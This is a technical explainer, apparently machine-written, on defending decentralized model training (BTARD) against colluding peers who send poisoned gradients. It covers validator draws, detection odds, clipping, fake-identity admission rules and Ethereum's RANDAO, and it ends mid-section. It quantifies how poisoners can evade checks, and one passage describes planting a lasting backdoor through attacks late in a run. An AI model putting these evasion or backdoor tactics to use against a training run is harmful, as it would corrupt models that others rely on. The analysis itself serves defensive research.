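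Even rare failures add up, because there is a draw at every step. Suppose each of the 33 honest peers in the 64-peer run has a one-in-10,000 chance of missing a reveal at any step, while the colluders have perfect connections. After about 600 steps, the rule will have banned two honest peers on average. Even if the colluders have sent no false gradients, they then make up 31 of the remaining 62 peers, so BTARD's assumption of an honest majority no longer holds.

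A second rule can make this worse. Some violations are visible only to one peer, for example when another peer fails to send it a slice. The affected peer can't prove the violation, so BTARD lets it remove the other peer if it leaves too. This keeps colluders from abusing the rule, because they lose one of their own for each honest peer they remove. In the 64-peer run, one such exchange would leave 30 colluders among 62 peers, slightly less than their original share. But if the connection between two honest peers fails and one of them invokes the rule, both leave, and the colluders again make up half of the peers.

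Letting every peer miss one reveal without a ban would help honest volunteers, but it would also let 31 colluders force 31 repeats of the draw before any of them was banned. A longer deadline would give slow connections time to recover, but everyone else would have to wait longer whenever a peer disappeared.

Lee and Gee instead make it harder for an attacker to be last. Each participant hashes its string, then hashes the result. It publishes the second hash, then the first hash, and finally the string. The first hashes together determine the order in which participants must reveal their strings, so nobody can choose to go last. Participants also put down a deposit before they join. A single attacker among 64 peers would come last once in 64 draws on average, but if 31 of the peers collude, one of them comes last in 48% of draws. Revealing 64 strings one after another would also be slow over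 home connections. Lee and Gee leave a formal security proof to future work.

Another solution is to make withholding pointless. *SoK* (Raikwar and Gligoroski, 2022) surveys protocols based on secret sharing, in which each participant splits its string into encrypted shares and distributes them to the others. If the participant later goes silent, a large enough group can reconstruct the string from the shares. An attacker therefore can't stop the draw, and there is no need to ban a volunteer whose connection fails. The drawback is that these protocols require more communication. In BTARD's draw, each peer publishes three short values. In a basic secret-sharing scheme with 64 peers, each peer prepares a share for each of the other 63, for a total of 4,032 shares per draw, although newer designs require less communication.

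Drawing less often would also save communication. In *Giskard* (2026), a system for combining many participants' model updates, the participants agree on a random seed once, during setup, and use it to form all their committees. Giskard's guarantee requires that fewer than a quarter of the participants are corrupt and that the attacker chose them in advance. BTARD couldn't reuse a seed this way to pick validators, because after the first draw every poisoner would know which steps were safe to attack.

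## BTARD: the chance of catching a poisoner when validators collude

A poisoner often escapes detection even when the draw is fair, because it may not be chosen as a target or its validator may be a colluder. How long it goes undetected depends on the number of peers, validators and colluders.

### The chance of a ban after one attack

BTARD's draw gives every peer the same chance of becoming one of the m validators or one of their m targets. Gorbunov and colleagues note that a false gradient is caught only if the target's validator is honest.

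A given poisoner is a target with probability m/n. Its validator is then equally likely to be any of the other n − 1 peers, of which n − b are honest. The chance that an attack leads to a ban is therefore

p = (m/n) · (n − b)/(n − 1).

With 16 peers, seven of them colluding, and one validator per step, the chance p of catching a poisoner on each attack is 1/16 × 9/15, or 3.75%. The poisoner therefore makes about 27 attacks (1/p) on average before being banned. With no accomplices, it would face a 6.25% chance of being caught each time and last 16 attacks on average.

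For a run with 64 peers, the formula gives these chances, with the average number of attacks before a ban in brackets:

| Colluders | Share δ | 1 validator | 4 validators | 16 validators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.6% (64) | 6.3% (16) | 25% (4) |
| 6 | 9% | 1.4% (70) | 5.8% (17) | 23% (4) |
| 16 | 25% | 1.2% (84) | 4.8% (21) | 19% (5) |
| 31 | 48% | 0.8% (122) | 3.3% (31) | 13% (8) |

Collusion has a limited effect on the chance of catching a poisoner. As long as fewer than half of the peers collude, the second factor in the formula stays above one half, so a poisoner with many accomplices takes less than twice as long to catch as one with none. The number of validators matters more, but validators don't train while they check, so having 16 validators among 64 peers takes a quarter of the computing power away from training.

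The proofs in Gorbunov and colleagues use a simpler lower bound for p, m/n. Strictly, this is too high at the start of a run, when all the colluders are still present. The proofs allow only about 10% of peers to collude, so the error is under 10% and doesn't affect the conclusions. With seven colluders among 16 peers, though, m/n gives 6.25%, while the actual chance is 3.75%.

### Attacking less often, or taking turns

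A poisoner that attacks only now and then lasts longer, but it doesn't get more attacks. Each attack carries the same risk p of being caught, so the chance of getting through k attacks is (1 − p)^k, however far apart they are. In the 16-peer example, a poisoner survives ten attacks 68% of the time and 100 attacks 2% of the time.

A poisoner that attacks on a share s of steps lasts 1/(sp) steps on average. It lasts 27 steps if it attacks on every step and 267 if it attacks on every tenth, and makes about 27 attacks in both cases. The slower attack spreads the same damage over more time, which gives honest peers more chance to repair it. In Bayanihan, a saboteur could benefit from cheating less often, because it lost all its answers from the batch when it failed a test. A poisoner in BTARD doesn't have this reason to attack less often, because it has no earlier work to protect.

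A group of colluders does worse than the figure of 27 suggests, because each ban makes the remaining colluders easier to catch. If all seven attack at every step, the chance that a draw exposes one of them is 7/16 × 9/15, or about 26%, so the first ban takes about four steps on average. Six colluders then remain among 15 peers, and the next draw is more likely to give each of them an honest validator. The last colluder is alone with nine honest peers, has a 10% chance of being caught at each step and lasts ten steps on average. Banning all seven takes 37 steps on average.

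During those 37 steps, the seven send about 124 false gradients, or 18 each, only slightly more than the 16 that a poisoner without accomplices would send. Taking turns doesn't help them either. If one attacks while the rest train honestly and approve its work, the group still sends 124 false gradients on average, but over 124 steps.

These totals hold only if bans are permanent. If each banned colluder could return under a new identity, the group would never shrink, and each new identity would allow another 27 attacks.

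### What a forecast would be worth

All of this depends on the poisoner not knowing when a check is coming. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) extends random checks to a wider class of problems, such as training two models against each other. The paper explicitly assumes that attackers may know everything except when each of them will be checked.

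Suppose a poisoner in the 16-peer run could see every draw in advance. It would send an honest gradient on the 3.75% of steps when an honest peer was about to check it, and false gradients the rest of the time. Over the 25,000 steps of the image-classifier runs in Gorbunov and colleagues, it could send about 22,500 false gradients without being caught, excluding the steps when it is itself a validator. That is more than 800 times as many as a poisoner that has to guess.

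To avoid being caught, a poisoner would only need to know when it was a target, not who its validator was. It could then skip attacking in those steps, giving up one attack in 16.

A partial forecast is worth much less. If the poisoner foresees a share r of the dangerous draws and attacks whenever it has no warning, its average number of attacks is

(1 − rp) / ((1 − r)p).

| Dangerous draws foreseen | Average attacks before a ban |
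|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| 50% | 52 |
| 90% | 258 |
| 99% | 2,568 |
| All | No ban |

A leak that reveals half of the dangerous draws does about as much harm as halving the number of validators, m. The protocol could make up for that by doubling m. If the leak revealed 99% of the dangerous draws, the protocol would need about 100 times as many checks, which is impossible with 16 peers.

### Why one honest validator is enough

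When an honest validator finds a false gradient, it accuses the peer it checked. Every other peer then repeats the calculation and blocks either the accused peer or the accuser. Honest peers work from the same published data, so they reach the same decision without a vote that colluders could win.

The same rule covers false averages. If a peer averages a slice wrongly and others vouch for false numbers to hide it, an accusation can get all of them banned.

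Each accusation makes every peer compute an extra gradient, so colluders could try to slow the run down with false accusations. But each accusation, true or false, removes at least one colluder, so seven colluders can cause at most seven accusations. Among 16 peers, that adds around 100 gradients to the about 400,000 computed in a 25,000-step run.

Because the rule compares exact hashes, it could also ban an honest peer whose graphics card rounds differently. The language-model experiments didn't test this, because all 16 machines used the same type of card.

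Tupitsa and colleagues use a simpler rule. A server draws the validators and targets, and when a validator reports a mismatch, the server removes both the validator and its target. Nobody has to repeat the calculation, and each report removes at least one attacker, but it can also remove an honest peer. With nine honest peers and seven colluders, seven reports could leave only two honest peers, while BTARD's accusation rule would keep all nine.

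The simpler rule performed well when there were fewer attackers. In one experiment, 20 workers, four of them malicious, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits even when the images were deliberately distorted. With one check per step, the simpler rule had the lowest error of the four methods compared, although a method without checks came close.

### More than one validator per target

BTARD gives each target one validator. If a system gave each target k validators, chosen independently, and one honest report were enough, the check would fail only if all k were colluders. The chance of that is about

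δ^k.

With 40% colluders, the chance that every validator checking a poisoner is a colluder is 40% for one validator, 16% for two and 6.4% for three. Under majority voting, three validators would fail to catch the poisoner 35% of the time, because two colluders could outvote the third validator. The exact chances are slightly lower in a small group, since the poisoner is one of the colluders, which leaves one fewer to be chosen as a validator.

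For deterrence, however, checking more targets is better than checking the same target again, because a second check adds nothing when the first validator is honest. Suppose 40% of peers collude and a system can run four checks per step. If it checks four targets once each, the chance of catching a given poisoner is about 4/n × 0.6, or 2.4/n. If it checks two targets twice each, the chance is about 2/n × 0.84, or 1.7/n.

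Checking a gradient with several validators makes more sense when the system uses the result to decide whether to accept it, because any false gradient they miss is then accepted. BTARD accepts every gradient before checking it, so it only needs to catch repeat offenders eventually.

### How much one attack can do

A few dozen attacks could still ruin a model if their size were unlimited. BTARD limits their effect with a clipping rule called CenteredClip, which searches for a point where the pulls of all the submitted gradients balance. Each gradient pulls the point towards itself with a force equal to its distance from the point, up to a maximum of τ, so moving a gradient beyond that distance doesn't increase its pull.

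Suppose nine honest peers submit 0 for a parameter, seven colluders submit 1,000, and τ is 1. The plain average is 437.5. Under clipping, the seven colluders pull with a total force of 7, and the nine honest peers balance this when the result is 7/9, or about 0.78. The colluders would get the same result if they submitted a million.

Gorbunov and colleagues give the largest possible shift as τ·b/n, which would be 0.44 here, with seven colluders among 16 peers. That is correct for one round of the calculation. When peers repeat it until the result settles, as they did in the experiments, the shift can reach τ·b/(n − b), almost twice as much, even if the honest gradients all agree.

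The checks limit the number of these shifts. If the seven colluders all attack at every step and each ban makes the next shift smaller, the shifts add up to about 14τ on average before the last ban. If they took turns instead, the total would fall to about 10τ. The effect on the model is the total multiplied by the learning rate, which is the size of the training step.

A smaller τ isn't always better. In the image-classifier experiments, a τ of 10 clipped almost no gradients during normal training, while a τ of 1 clipped almost half. The stronger clipping limited large attacks well, but it also reduced the influence of honest gradients, which helped colluders whose false gradients stayed within the normal range.

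Colluders that do the averaging can ignore the clipping rule and return a larger error, but only in the slices they average, which make up about b/n of the parameters. BTARD's random-direction test and its validators guard against this. The detailed protocol also makes each peer report whether an average lies too far from its own gradient. If more than half of the peers report that it does, all peers repeat the averaging. Unlike an accusation, this check requires a majority, so it depends on honest peers outnumbering colluders.

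### The cost in training steps

The proofs combine the limit on each attack with the limit on the number of attacks. They estimate how many steps BTARD needs before the true gradient is typically no larger than a small target ε, which means that training has almost levelled off. If peers know how many attackers are active at each step, the number of steps is proportional to

LΔ₀/ε² + LΔ₀σ²/(nε⁴) + nδσ²/(mε²).

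L measures how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters move, Δ₀ is the gap between the model's initial error and a lower limit on its error, and σ² measures how much gradients vary from batch to batch. The first two terms come from ordinary parallel training, and the attacks add the last. Since nδ is the number of colluders b, the last term is proportional to b/m, the ratio of colluders to validators.

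In practice, nobody knows how many attackers are active. The last term then becomes n times larger, n²δσ²/(mε²), because the proof assumes that a single attacker can do nearly as much harm as the whole group. In this version of the proof, peers take a plain average without clipping, and only the reports about distant averages limit the damage. Increasing the run from 16 to 64 peers, with the same share of colluders and the same number of validators, makes the last term 16 times larger. If the number of validators also increases fourfold, the term becomes four times larger.

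Attacks matter less when the target accuracy is high. Halving ε multiplies the second term (ordinary noise) by 16 but the last term (attacks) by only four, so noise eventually outweighs the attacks. Gorbunov and colleagues conclude that BTARD is then as fast as parallel training without malicious workers.

This doesn't apply to all language models. Their gradients can include extreme values so often that σ² isn't a useful measure, so the paper also analyses a version of BTARD with extra clipping. The bound for that version covers simpler, bowl-shaped (convex) problems. In that bound, the attacks multiply the total number of steps, and the proportion of extra steps doesn't shrink as accuracy improves.

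The main proofs also require that b is at most 0.1(n − m), which allows one attacker among 16 peers with one validator, and six among 64 peers with four validators. The experiments used seven and 31 attackers in these settings, so the evidence that BTARD works when almost half of the peers collude comes only from the experiments.

### Seven attackers out of 16

In the main experiments, from 2021 and 2022, 16 peers trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, to sort pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories, and seven of the peers attacked from step 1,000. Without attacks, the standard setup reached 93.5% accuracy. Malicious peers never accused anyone when they were drawn as validators.

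Gorbunov and colleagues tested seven attacks. In two crude ones, the colluders sent either the opposite of their true gradients or large vectors in a shared random direction, multiplied by 1,000 in both cases. In another, they trained on wrong labels, and in another they sent gradients that were 1,000 steps old.

The remaining attacks used knowledge of the honest peers' gradients. In inner product manipulation, the colluders send the honest average multiplied by a small negative number (−0.1 or −0.6 in the experiments). In "A Little Is Enough", they agree on false gradients that stay within the normal spread of honest ones.

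With the stronger clipping and one validator, the model recovered from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", from which it recovered reliably only with a second validator. This makes sense because clipping does little against gradients that look normal, while a second validator roughly halves how many times an attacker can act before being banned. Most of the other defences failed against most of the attacks, even though they had a trusted server.

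When nobody attacked, BTARD had little effect on final accuracy. Compared with ordinary averaging, accuracy was on average 0.6% lower with the stronger clipping and 0.1% higher with the weaker clipping.

Three variations gave similar or better results:

- When the attacks began at step 10,000 instead of step 1,000, the stronger clipping and two validators were still enough.
- When the colluders attacked only on every tenth step, each attack lasted ten times as long but had a weaker effect at its peak. One validator was enough with either clipping strength. The formula also predicts ten times the duration, or about 370 steps until the last ban, with the same 124 false gradients.
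- When only three peers were malicious, the attacks were much weaker, and one validator was again enough. The formula gives about 49 false gradients in total for three colluders.

In the main experiments, the honest peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. With one validator, the formula predicts that this takes 37 steps on average, or about 40 after allowing for targets that have no gradient to check because they spent the previous step validating. The predicted chance of needing more than 150 steps is below one in 10,000. The experimental result is consistent with the formula but too imprecise to confirm it.

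### Language models and 64 peers

A second set of experiments trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on text from Wikipedia. There were again 16 peers, seven of them malicious, and one validator. The attacks began at step 1,000 or step 5,000. Some attacks sharply increased the model's error, but the model recovered much faster than it would have if training had restarted from scratch. Recovery was faster with the stronger clipping.

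These experiments left out "A Little Is Enough" and inner product manipulation because the colluders would have needed an extra round of averaging at every step to learn the honest gradients, which was hard to do efficiently on separate machines. Real attackers would also face this obstacle, but the attack that required a second validator on the image classifier was never tested on the language model.

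Clipping took less than 3% of a normal 28.6-second training step, even on an ordinary processor. During an attack, the calculation took longer to converge, but its share of the step time stayed below 4%.

The largest experiment used 64 machines, 31 of them attackers, with four validators. Because of the cost, Gorbunov and colleagues tested only the two attacks that had been most effective in the smaller language-model runs, once each. In both runs, the honest peers banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the model returned to its original learning curve after about 150 steps.

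This is slower than the formula predicts. With four validators, banning all 31 should take 50 to 60 steps on average, and rarely more than 100. The paper doesn't compare its results with a prediction, so the cause is unclear. A ban comes one step after a failed check, but that delay is far too short to explain the gap. Other delays in a real system may give poisoners more attacks than the formula predicts, but two runs are too few to estimate how many more.

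### Attacks outside the experiments

The malicious validators approved one another's work but never made false accusations, so these experiments did not test the rule that bans false accusers. *SENTINEL* later studied coordinated attacks on training in which each machine holds only some of the model's layers, and its checks remained effective when up to 60% of the malicious workers coordinated.

The experiments also judged damage by test accuracy or training error, and a hidden backdoor may not affect either. A backdoored model might behave normally except when a particular phrase appears, so a recovered learning curve wouldn't show whether the backdoor was gone. The 124 false gradients that seven colluders can expect to send may be harmless if they only make the model temporarily worse, but nobody tested whether they are enough to plant a lasting backdoor.

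Such an attack could be easier near the end of the run. All the attacks in the experiments began early enough for thousands of honest steps to follow. If the colluders instead behave honestly until the last 20 steps and then attack together, then by the formula several of them will probably still be in the run when it ends. A ban at that point would barely affect them, and there would be no honest steps left to repair the model.

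## BTARD: making false identities cost computation

The calculations so far treat every peer as a separate participant. This works for BTARD's basic protocol because it starts with a fixed list of peers, which only gets shorter as attackers are banned. An open run also has to admit newcomers, who are identified only by a public key, and anyone can generate a key in a fraction of a second.

Suppose nine honest peers are training with one validator per step, and a single attacker joins under more and more names. The draw stays fair throughout, but it soon stops being useful:

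| False identities | Share δ | Chance that one attack leads to a ban | Average attacks before a ban | Chance that a step exposes any colluder, if all attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 44% | 3.75% | 27 | 26% |
| 91 | 91% | 0.09% | 1,100 | 8% |
| 991 | 99% | 0.0009% | 111,000 | 0.9% |

In the last row, each identity could attack an expected 111,000 times, more than four times the number of steps in the image-classifier runs. Clipping also fails, because its balance point lies close to the majority's value. If the nine honest peers submit 0, the 91 colluders submit 1,000 and τ is 1, the result is about 999.9.

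### Douceur's argument

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) argued that a large network without a central authority has no practical way to stop one actor from posing as many. A peer receives messages signed with various keys but never sees the machines behind them. If no authority vouches for the keys, the peer can only test them itself or rely on peers it has already accepted.

A test can show that two identities belong to different machines only if it requires more work than one machine could do in the time allowed. In one of Douceur's examples, a puzzle, the tester sends a random number y, and the newcomer has to find values x and z such that the hash of x, y and z ends in a given number of binary zeros. Each extra zero doubles the average work of finding an answer, while checking one takes a single hash.

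The weakest honest participant has to be able to pass such a test, so an attacker with ten times that participant's resources can pose as ten participants. The tests also have to happen simultaneously, because otherwise the attacker can use the same processor to solve the puzzle for one identity after another without limit. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) compares its own reputation system with a voting scheme that requires five seconds of processor work from each new identity. At that rate, one processor can produce 720 identities an hour.

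Relying on accepted peers to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If q peers are enough, an attacker who gets q identities accepted can vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with one weak machine can gain extra identities if the honest peers hold their tests at different times. With 16 honest peers, four of whom must vouch for each newcomer, it can present one identity to the first four peers, another to the next four, and so on, and get four identities accepted.

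Douceur concluded that resource tests work only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and a newcomer needs more vouchers than there are attackers. He considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

### The admission rule

Gorbunov and colleagues accept that an attacker with more computing power will have more influence. Their aim is to stop it from gaining any more by inventing identities. The entry test is the training work itself:

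1. A newcomer computes a gradient at every step, like everyone else, and publishes its hash in a signed public record. The other peers leave this gradient out of the average, and the newcomer can't average slices or act as a validator.
2. From time to time, the random draw picks a validator to recompute one of the newcomer's gradients. If the gradient is false, the peers ban the newcomer.
3. After T approvals by randomly drawn validators, the newcomer becomes trusted and its gradients start to count.
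4. A trusted peer has to go on publishing hashes. A single missing or false one leads to a ban, and the peer loses everything it has earned.
5. If there are t trusted peers, at most t/2 newcomers can be on trial at once. The others wait in a queue.

The cap on newcomers stops an attacker from flooding the run with applicants and using up the checks. Suppose eight newcomers join 16 trusted peers, seven of whom are colluding. If the draw picks its target from all 24, the chance of catching a trusted poisoner on each attack falls from 3.75% to 2.5%, but the cap keeps it from falling further.

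Because the test never ends, an attacker can't pass it with one identity and then use the same computer for the next. Suppose identity A is already trusted, and the attacker now computes gradients only for identity B. B must pass T honest checks to become trusted, and A must avoid all honest checks until then. If each honest check is equally likely to fall on A or B, the chance that the first T all fall on B is (1/2)^T, or about one in 1,000 for T = 10.

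The two identities can't share a gradient either, because BTARD gives them different batches. The rule assumes there is no shortcut, such as reusing a gradient from another peer or an earlier step.

### Splitting one computer between identities

An attacker could also divide the computer's time. At each step it computes an honest gradient for A with probability p and for B otherwise, and publishes a random hash for the one it neglects. (Here p is the share of steps computed for A, not the chance of catching a poisoner.) A passes one honest check with probability p and T checks with probability p^T. B passes T checks with probability (1 − p)^T. The expected number of trusted identities is therefore

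p^T + (1 − p)^T.

If T is 1, the sum p^T + (1 − p)^T always equals 1, so the attacker loses nothing by splitting. If T is greater than 1, the sum is less than 1 for any p between 0 and 1, because p^T is less than p and (1 − p)^T is less than 1 − p. It equals 1 only when the computer always works for the same identity. With T = 10, an even split gives an average of 0.002 trusted identities, and a 90:10 split gives only 0.35.

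The same reasoning applies to a group. Seven computers can compute at most seven honest gradients per step, and spreading these over more than seven identities reduces the expected number of identities that pass.

However, an attacker might accept a low average in return for a small chance of holding many identities at once. If m identities share one computer equally (m no longer means validators here), each passes T checks with probability m^(−T). The chance that all of them pass is

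m^(−Tm).

For two identities, this is about one in 1,000 if T is 5 and one in a million if T is 10. For three identities, it is one in 14 million if T is 5. Gorbunov and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep trying until it succeeds, and recommend raising T until the chance is negligible.

Colluders can also pool their computers. To outnumber nine honest peers, seven colluders need ten identities, and they can compute honest gradients for each identity on 70% of steps. All ten then pass with probability 0.7^(10T), which is 2.8% for T = 1, 0.08% for T = 2, and one in 56 million for T = 5.

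### How long a newcomer waits

In this part of the paper, k stands for the number of validators per step, which earlier sections called m. The draw picks a given peer as a target on k/n of steps, and a share 1 − δ of validators are honest. The average time needed for T honest checks is therefore

T · n / (k(1 − δ)) steps.

With n = 16, k = 1 and δ = 7/16, an honest validator checks a given newcomer about once every 28.4 steps (16 ÷ (9/16)). Ten checks take about 284 steps and 100 take about 2,844.

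Gorbunov and colleagues suggest setting T high enough for the model to recover from an attack before the banned attackers can earn trust again. In their experiments, 10% of training time was more than three times the longest recovery, even when almost half the peers were malicious. For the 25,000-step image classifier, that means a trial of 2,500 steps, or a T of about 88. When only three of the 16 peers were malicious, 1% of training time was enough, or a T of about 13.

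The trial also requires a lot of computation from honest newcomers. With T = 88 and no attackers, each newcomer computes about 1,400 gradients that never enter the model. Dropped connections add to this work. If an honest newcomer has a one-in-10,000 chance of missing any given step, 22% of them will fail a 2,500-step trial and have to start again.

### Where the rule breaks down

Both the splitting formula and the waiting time count only honest checks. The peers don't know which validators are honest, so the rule as written also has to count approvals from colluders. If seven of the 16 trusted peers collude, an identity that computes nothing can earn trust if every validator it meets is a colluder. The chance of this is (7/16)^T, which is 19% for T = 2, 1.6% for T = 5 and about one in 3,900 for T = 10. The attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, so even T = 10 may be too low.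 At T = 88 the chance is negligible.

Colluders also save work when they are drawn as validators. A colluder can approve an accomplice's gradient without recomputing it, copy the published hashes into its own record, and use the time to compute a gradient for another identity. It can safely do the same when its target is an honest peer. In the run with 64 peers, 31 colluders and four validators, colluders fill 1.9 of the four validator places on average. Skipping all these checks would free almost enough computing power for two more identities, which would give them as many identities as the 33 honest peers. The spare time would come irregularly, so the extra identities would sometimes have to publish false hashes. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore require the attackers' share of computing power to stay below half by a margin that the researchers expect to be small.

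Banned attackers can always return by going through another trial. Each new identity must pass T honest checks to earn trust and then attacks until roughly the next honest check, so it computes about T honest gradients for each false one. With a 2,500-step trial, one computer could repeat this about ten times in a 25,000-step run and send around 260 false gradients instead of 27.

Gorbunov and colleagues claim rigorous guarantees only for runs without newcomers, because their convergence proofs rely on attackers running out of identities. They call the admission rule a heuristic. Their experiments used fixed groups of peers, so nobody has measured how well the rule works in practice.

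A bigger problem is the assumption that attackers control less than half of the computing power. In a small run, an attacker can break this assumption by renting enough hardware for a few hours. The language-model runs took two to three days on 16 machines with one T4 graphics card each, so a trial lasting 10% of the run would take five to seven hours. If nine peers are honest and an attacker wants ten identities, the cap lets in four during the first trial period and six during the second, when there are 13 trusted peers. The attacker needs four cards for both periods and six more for the second, or about 70 to 100 card-hours in total. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents per card-hour, that costs $35 to $50.

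An attacker with ten identities against nine honest peers could use BTARD's one-for-one removal rule to expel every honest peer and still have one identity left. Gaining a majority takes more hardware in a larger run, because the attacker has to match what the honest peers have.

The attacker may not need ten cards. The rule's analysis treats all computers as identical, but a card ten times as fast as a T4 could compute gradients for ten identities in the time an honest peer takes for one. This is Douceur's point about unequal resources. *Reliable Information Acquisition in the Presence of Malicious Sources* (Staab, 2010) adds that resource tests don't help against botnets, networks of other people's machines that an attacker has taken over. Each of those machines can pass the test properly.

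### Charging money or checking credentials

A system can also ask newcomers for money or for proof of who they are. Each requirement keeps out some honest participants:

| Entry requirement | What another identity costs | What a banned attacker loses | Who can't join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | A computer during the trial and afterwards | The work done in the trial | People with slow computers or unreliable connections |
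| Stake | Another deposit | The deposit, if the system can confiscate it | People with no money to lock up |
| Vetting | Deceiving or bribing whoever issues credentials | The credential | People who can't or won't prove who they are |

In a stake-based system, a participant locks up money and usually gets influence in proportion to the amount. Biscotti, a blockchain-based training system, draws its checkers this way. Splitting a deposit gains nothing, because ten identities with 10 coins each have the same total weight as one with 100. Participants don't need to go through a long trial, but a rich attacker can buy a majority without owning any graphics cards.

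When BTARD bans an identity, the attacker loses the work spent earning it but keeps the computer and can use it to earn another identity. If the attacker has to put down a deposit instead, the system can confiscate it, which blockchain developers call slashing. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) compares computing power and deposits as defenses against attacks on blockchains. Where influence comes from computing power, the paper's examples of expensive attacks all involve a collapse in value, such as a fall in the currency's price, which also hurts honest participants. Slashing can make an attack expensive without such a collapse, provided that the system identifies at least some of the attackers and leaves honest participants' deposits alone.

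A recomputation check can identify attackers. If BTARD took a $100 deposit from each of 16 peers, seven of them colluding, a poisoner would lose the deposit after 27 attacks on average, so each false gradient would cost about $3.75. Missed messages are harder to punish fairly, because if the system also confiscated deposits for those, volunteers with poor connections would lose money as well as their places.

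Vetting brings back the central authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive and slow in a large system. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

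Some open runs use a lighter form of vetting. Avraham and colleagues call Agora permissionless, but a central service, the Authorizer, decides which machines may join. It requires each machine to log in under an account, and can check that the machine runs unmodified software and has a fast enough connection, which for their run meant at least 200 megabits per second. The Authorizer then signs a short-lived credential that other peers can verify without contacting it. The operator can remove a participant by refusing to renew the credential. One person may hold several accounts, so the protection against false identities depends on how hard it is to open a second one.

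Stricter vetting is possible when participants are already licensed. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, simulated ten hospitals training a model on records of 546,028 admissions to predict which patients would die in hospital. An authority such as a licensing board gives each hospital a credential, and the system ignores updates from anyone without one. When false hospitals were added until they made up 60% of the participants, the system rejected all their updates, and the model performed as well as it had without an attack.

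Without credentials, three averaging rules designed to resist outliers worked while the false hospitals were a minority, but all three failed when half of the participants were false hospitals that had trained on real records with the outcomes reversed.

The credential check depends on the authority being honest, and it did not stop real hospitals from poisoning the model. When one or two of the largest hospitals reversed the outcomes in their own data, the system accepted their updates because their credentials were valid. Adding a rule that takes the median value for each parameter protected the model against attacks by both real and false hospitals. A recomputation check would have missed the real hospitals' attack because it can't detect poisoned data.

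## Ethereum's RANDAO: a random draw that its last contributors can bias

Ethereum, the blockchain behind the second-largest cryptocurrency, also assigns its checkers by a public draw, but it is far more lenient than BTARD about missing contributions. More than a million validators run the chain, each with at least 32 ETH (Ethereum's currency) at stake. The protocol divides time into 12-second slots and groups 32 slots into an epoch of 6.4 minutes. For each slot, the draw picks a proposer, which can add a block of transactions for a reward, and a committee, which votes on which block the chain should continue from.

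### What each proposer contributes

RANDAO is a 256-bit number that changes with every block:

1. The proposer signs the number of the current epoch with its private key and puts the signature in its block.
2. The other validators check the signature against the proposer's public key. If it is wrong, they reject the block.
3. They hash the signature and combine the hash with the current RANDAO value using XOR.
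4. If the proposer publishes no block, the value stays as it was.

The value at the end of an epoch decides who does what in the epoch after next.

BTARD's peers choose their own random strings, so they have to commit to them first. An Ethereum proposer doesn't need to commit, because its key and the epoch number allow only one valid signature. The proposer can compute that signature at any time, but nobody without the private key can. According to eth2book.info's *Randomness*, an earlier design used commitments, but signatures achieved the same thing more simply. In that design, each validator would have hashed a secret number thousands of times, registered the result, and then revealed one layer per block.

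An attacker could still try to register a key that would produce a useful signature, but would have to predict the draw to choose one. Ethereum makes this hard by delaying every new validator's entry by four epochs. Even if only 10% of validators were online and honest, the chance of predicting the draw that far ahead would be about one in 25,000, according to eth2book.info.

The proposer's only remaining choice is whether to publish its block. If it withholds the block, it loses the reward and its signature stays out of the mix. Withholding is useful only at the end of an epoch, because any later honest signature changes the value in a way the attacker can't predict.

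An attacker can also try to exclude an honest proposer's signature by forking the chain so that validators abandon that proposer's block. *Forking the RANDAO* points out that finalizing blocks faster would rule out the longer forks.

### Holding the last two slots

Suppose an attacker with 20% of the stake holds slots 31 and 32 through two validators. After slot 30, the RANDAO value, shortened here to four bits, is 0101. The attacker's signatures hash to 0011 and 1001. The attacker can compute all four possible results, and the proposers each would select, before deciding which of its two blocks to publish.

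The attacker wins 6.4 of the 32 slots in an average epoch. With invented numbers of slots, its choice might look like this:

| Blocks published | Result | Slots won | Blocks given up | Final slots among those won | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1111 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Slot 31 only | 0110 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7.00 |
| Slot 32 only | 1100 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 7.66 |
| Neither | 0101 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 7.00 |

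The total counts the slots won, subtracts the blocks given up, and adds extra value for final slots, which allow more manipulation later. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) calculated that for a 20% attacker, the last slot is worth an extra 0.90 blocks and the last two are worth an extra 1.66. The attacker therefore withholds the block in slot 31 and publishes the one in slot 32, even though another choice would win more slots.

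With t final slots, the attacker can choose among

2^t outcomes.

An attacker who holds the last three slots can choose among eight outcomes, and one who holds the last ten can choose among 1,024, but long runs are rare. An attacker with a share α of the stake holds at least the last t slots with probability α^t. With 20% of the stake, the probability is 4% for two slots and 0.8% for three. A day has 225 epochs, so this attacker could choose among at least four outcomes about nine times a day. It would hold the last ten slots about once in ten million epochs.

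### The same choice in a training run

In BTARD, a peer that withholds its string loses its identity and can't foresee the new draw. An Ethereum proposer that withholds its contribution loses one block's reward but keeps its stake and its place, and it can see the alternative draws before deciding whether to withhold.

In the 16-peer example, with all seven colluders attacking at every step, a fair draw exposes one of them about 26% of the time. If two colluders could add their contributions last, as in RANDAO, they could choose among four outcomes. They would be caught only when all four exposed a colluder, which would happen about 0.5% of the time, or once in about 210 steps. If all seven could go last, they would have 128 outcomes to choose from and would almost never be caught.

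Ethereum can tolerate the weakness because its draw mostly decides who earns rewards. Its committees have more than 31,000 members each, so a few extra draws barely change the attacker's share of the votes. A draw that picks one validator for one gradient lacks the protection of a large committee.

BTARD's ban would also be hard to apply in Ethereum. Alpturer and Weinberg found that proposers missed 0.95% of blocks over about 18 months, presumably mostly because of ordinary faults. Expelling every validator that missed a block would remove many honest ones, just as BTARD's rule removes volunteers with poor connections.

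### How much the best strategy earns

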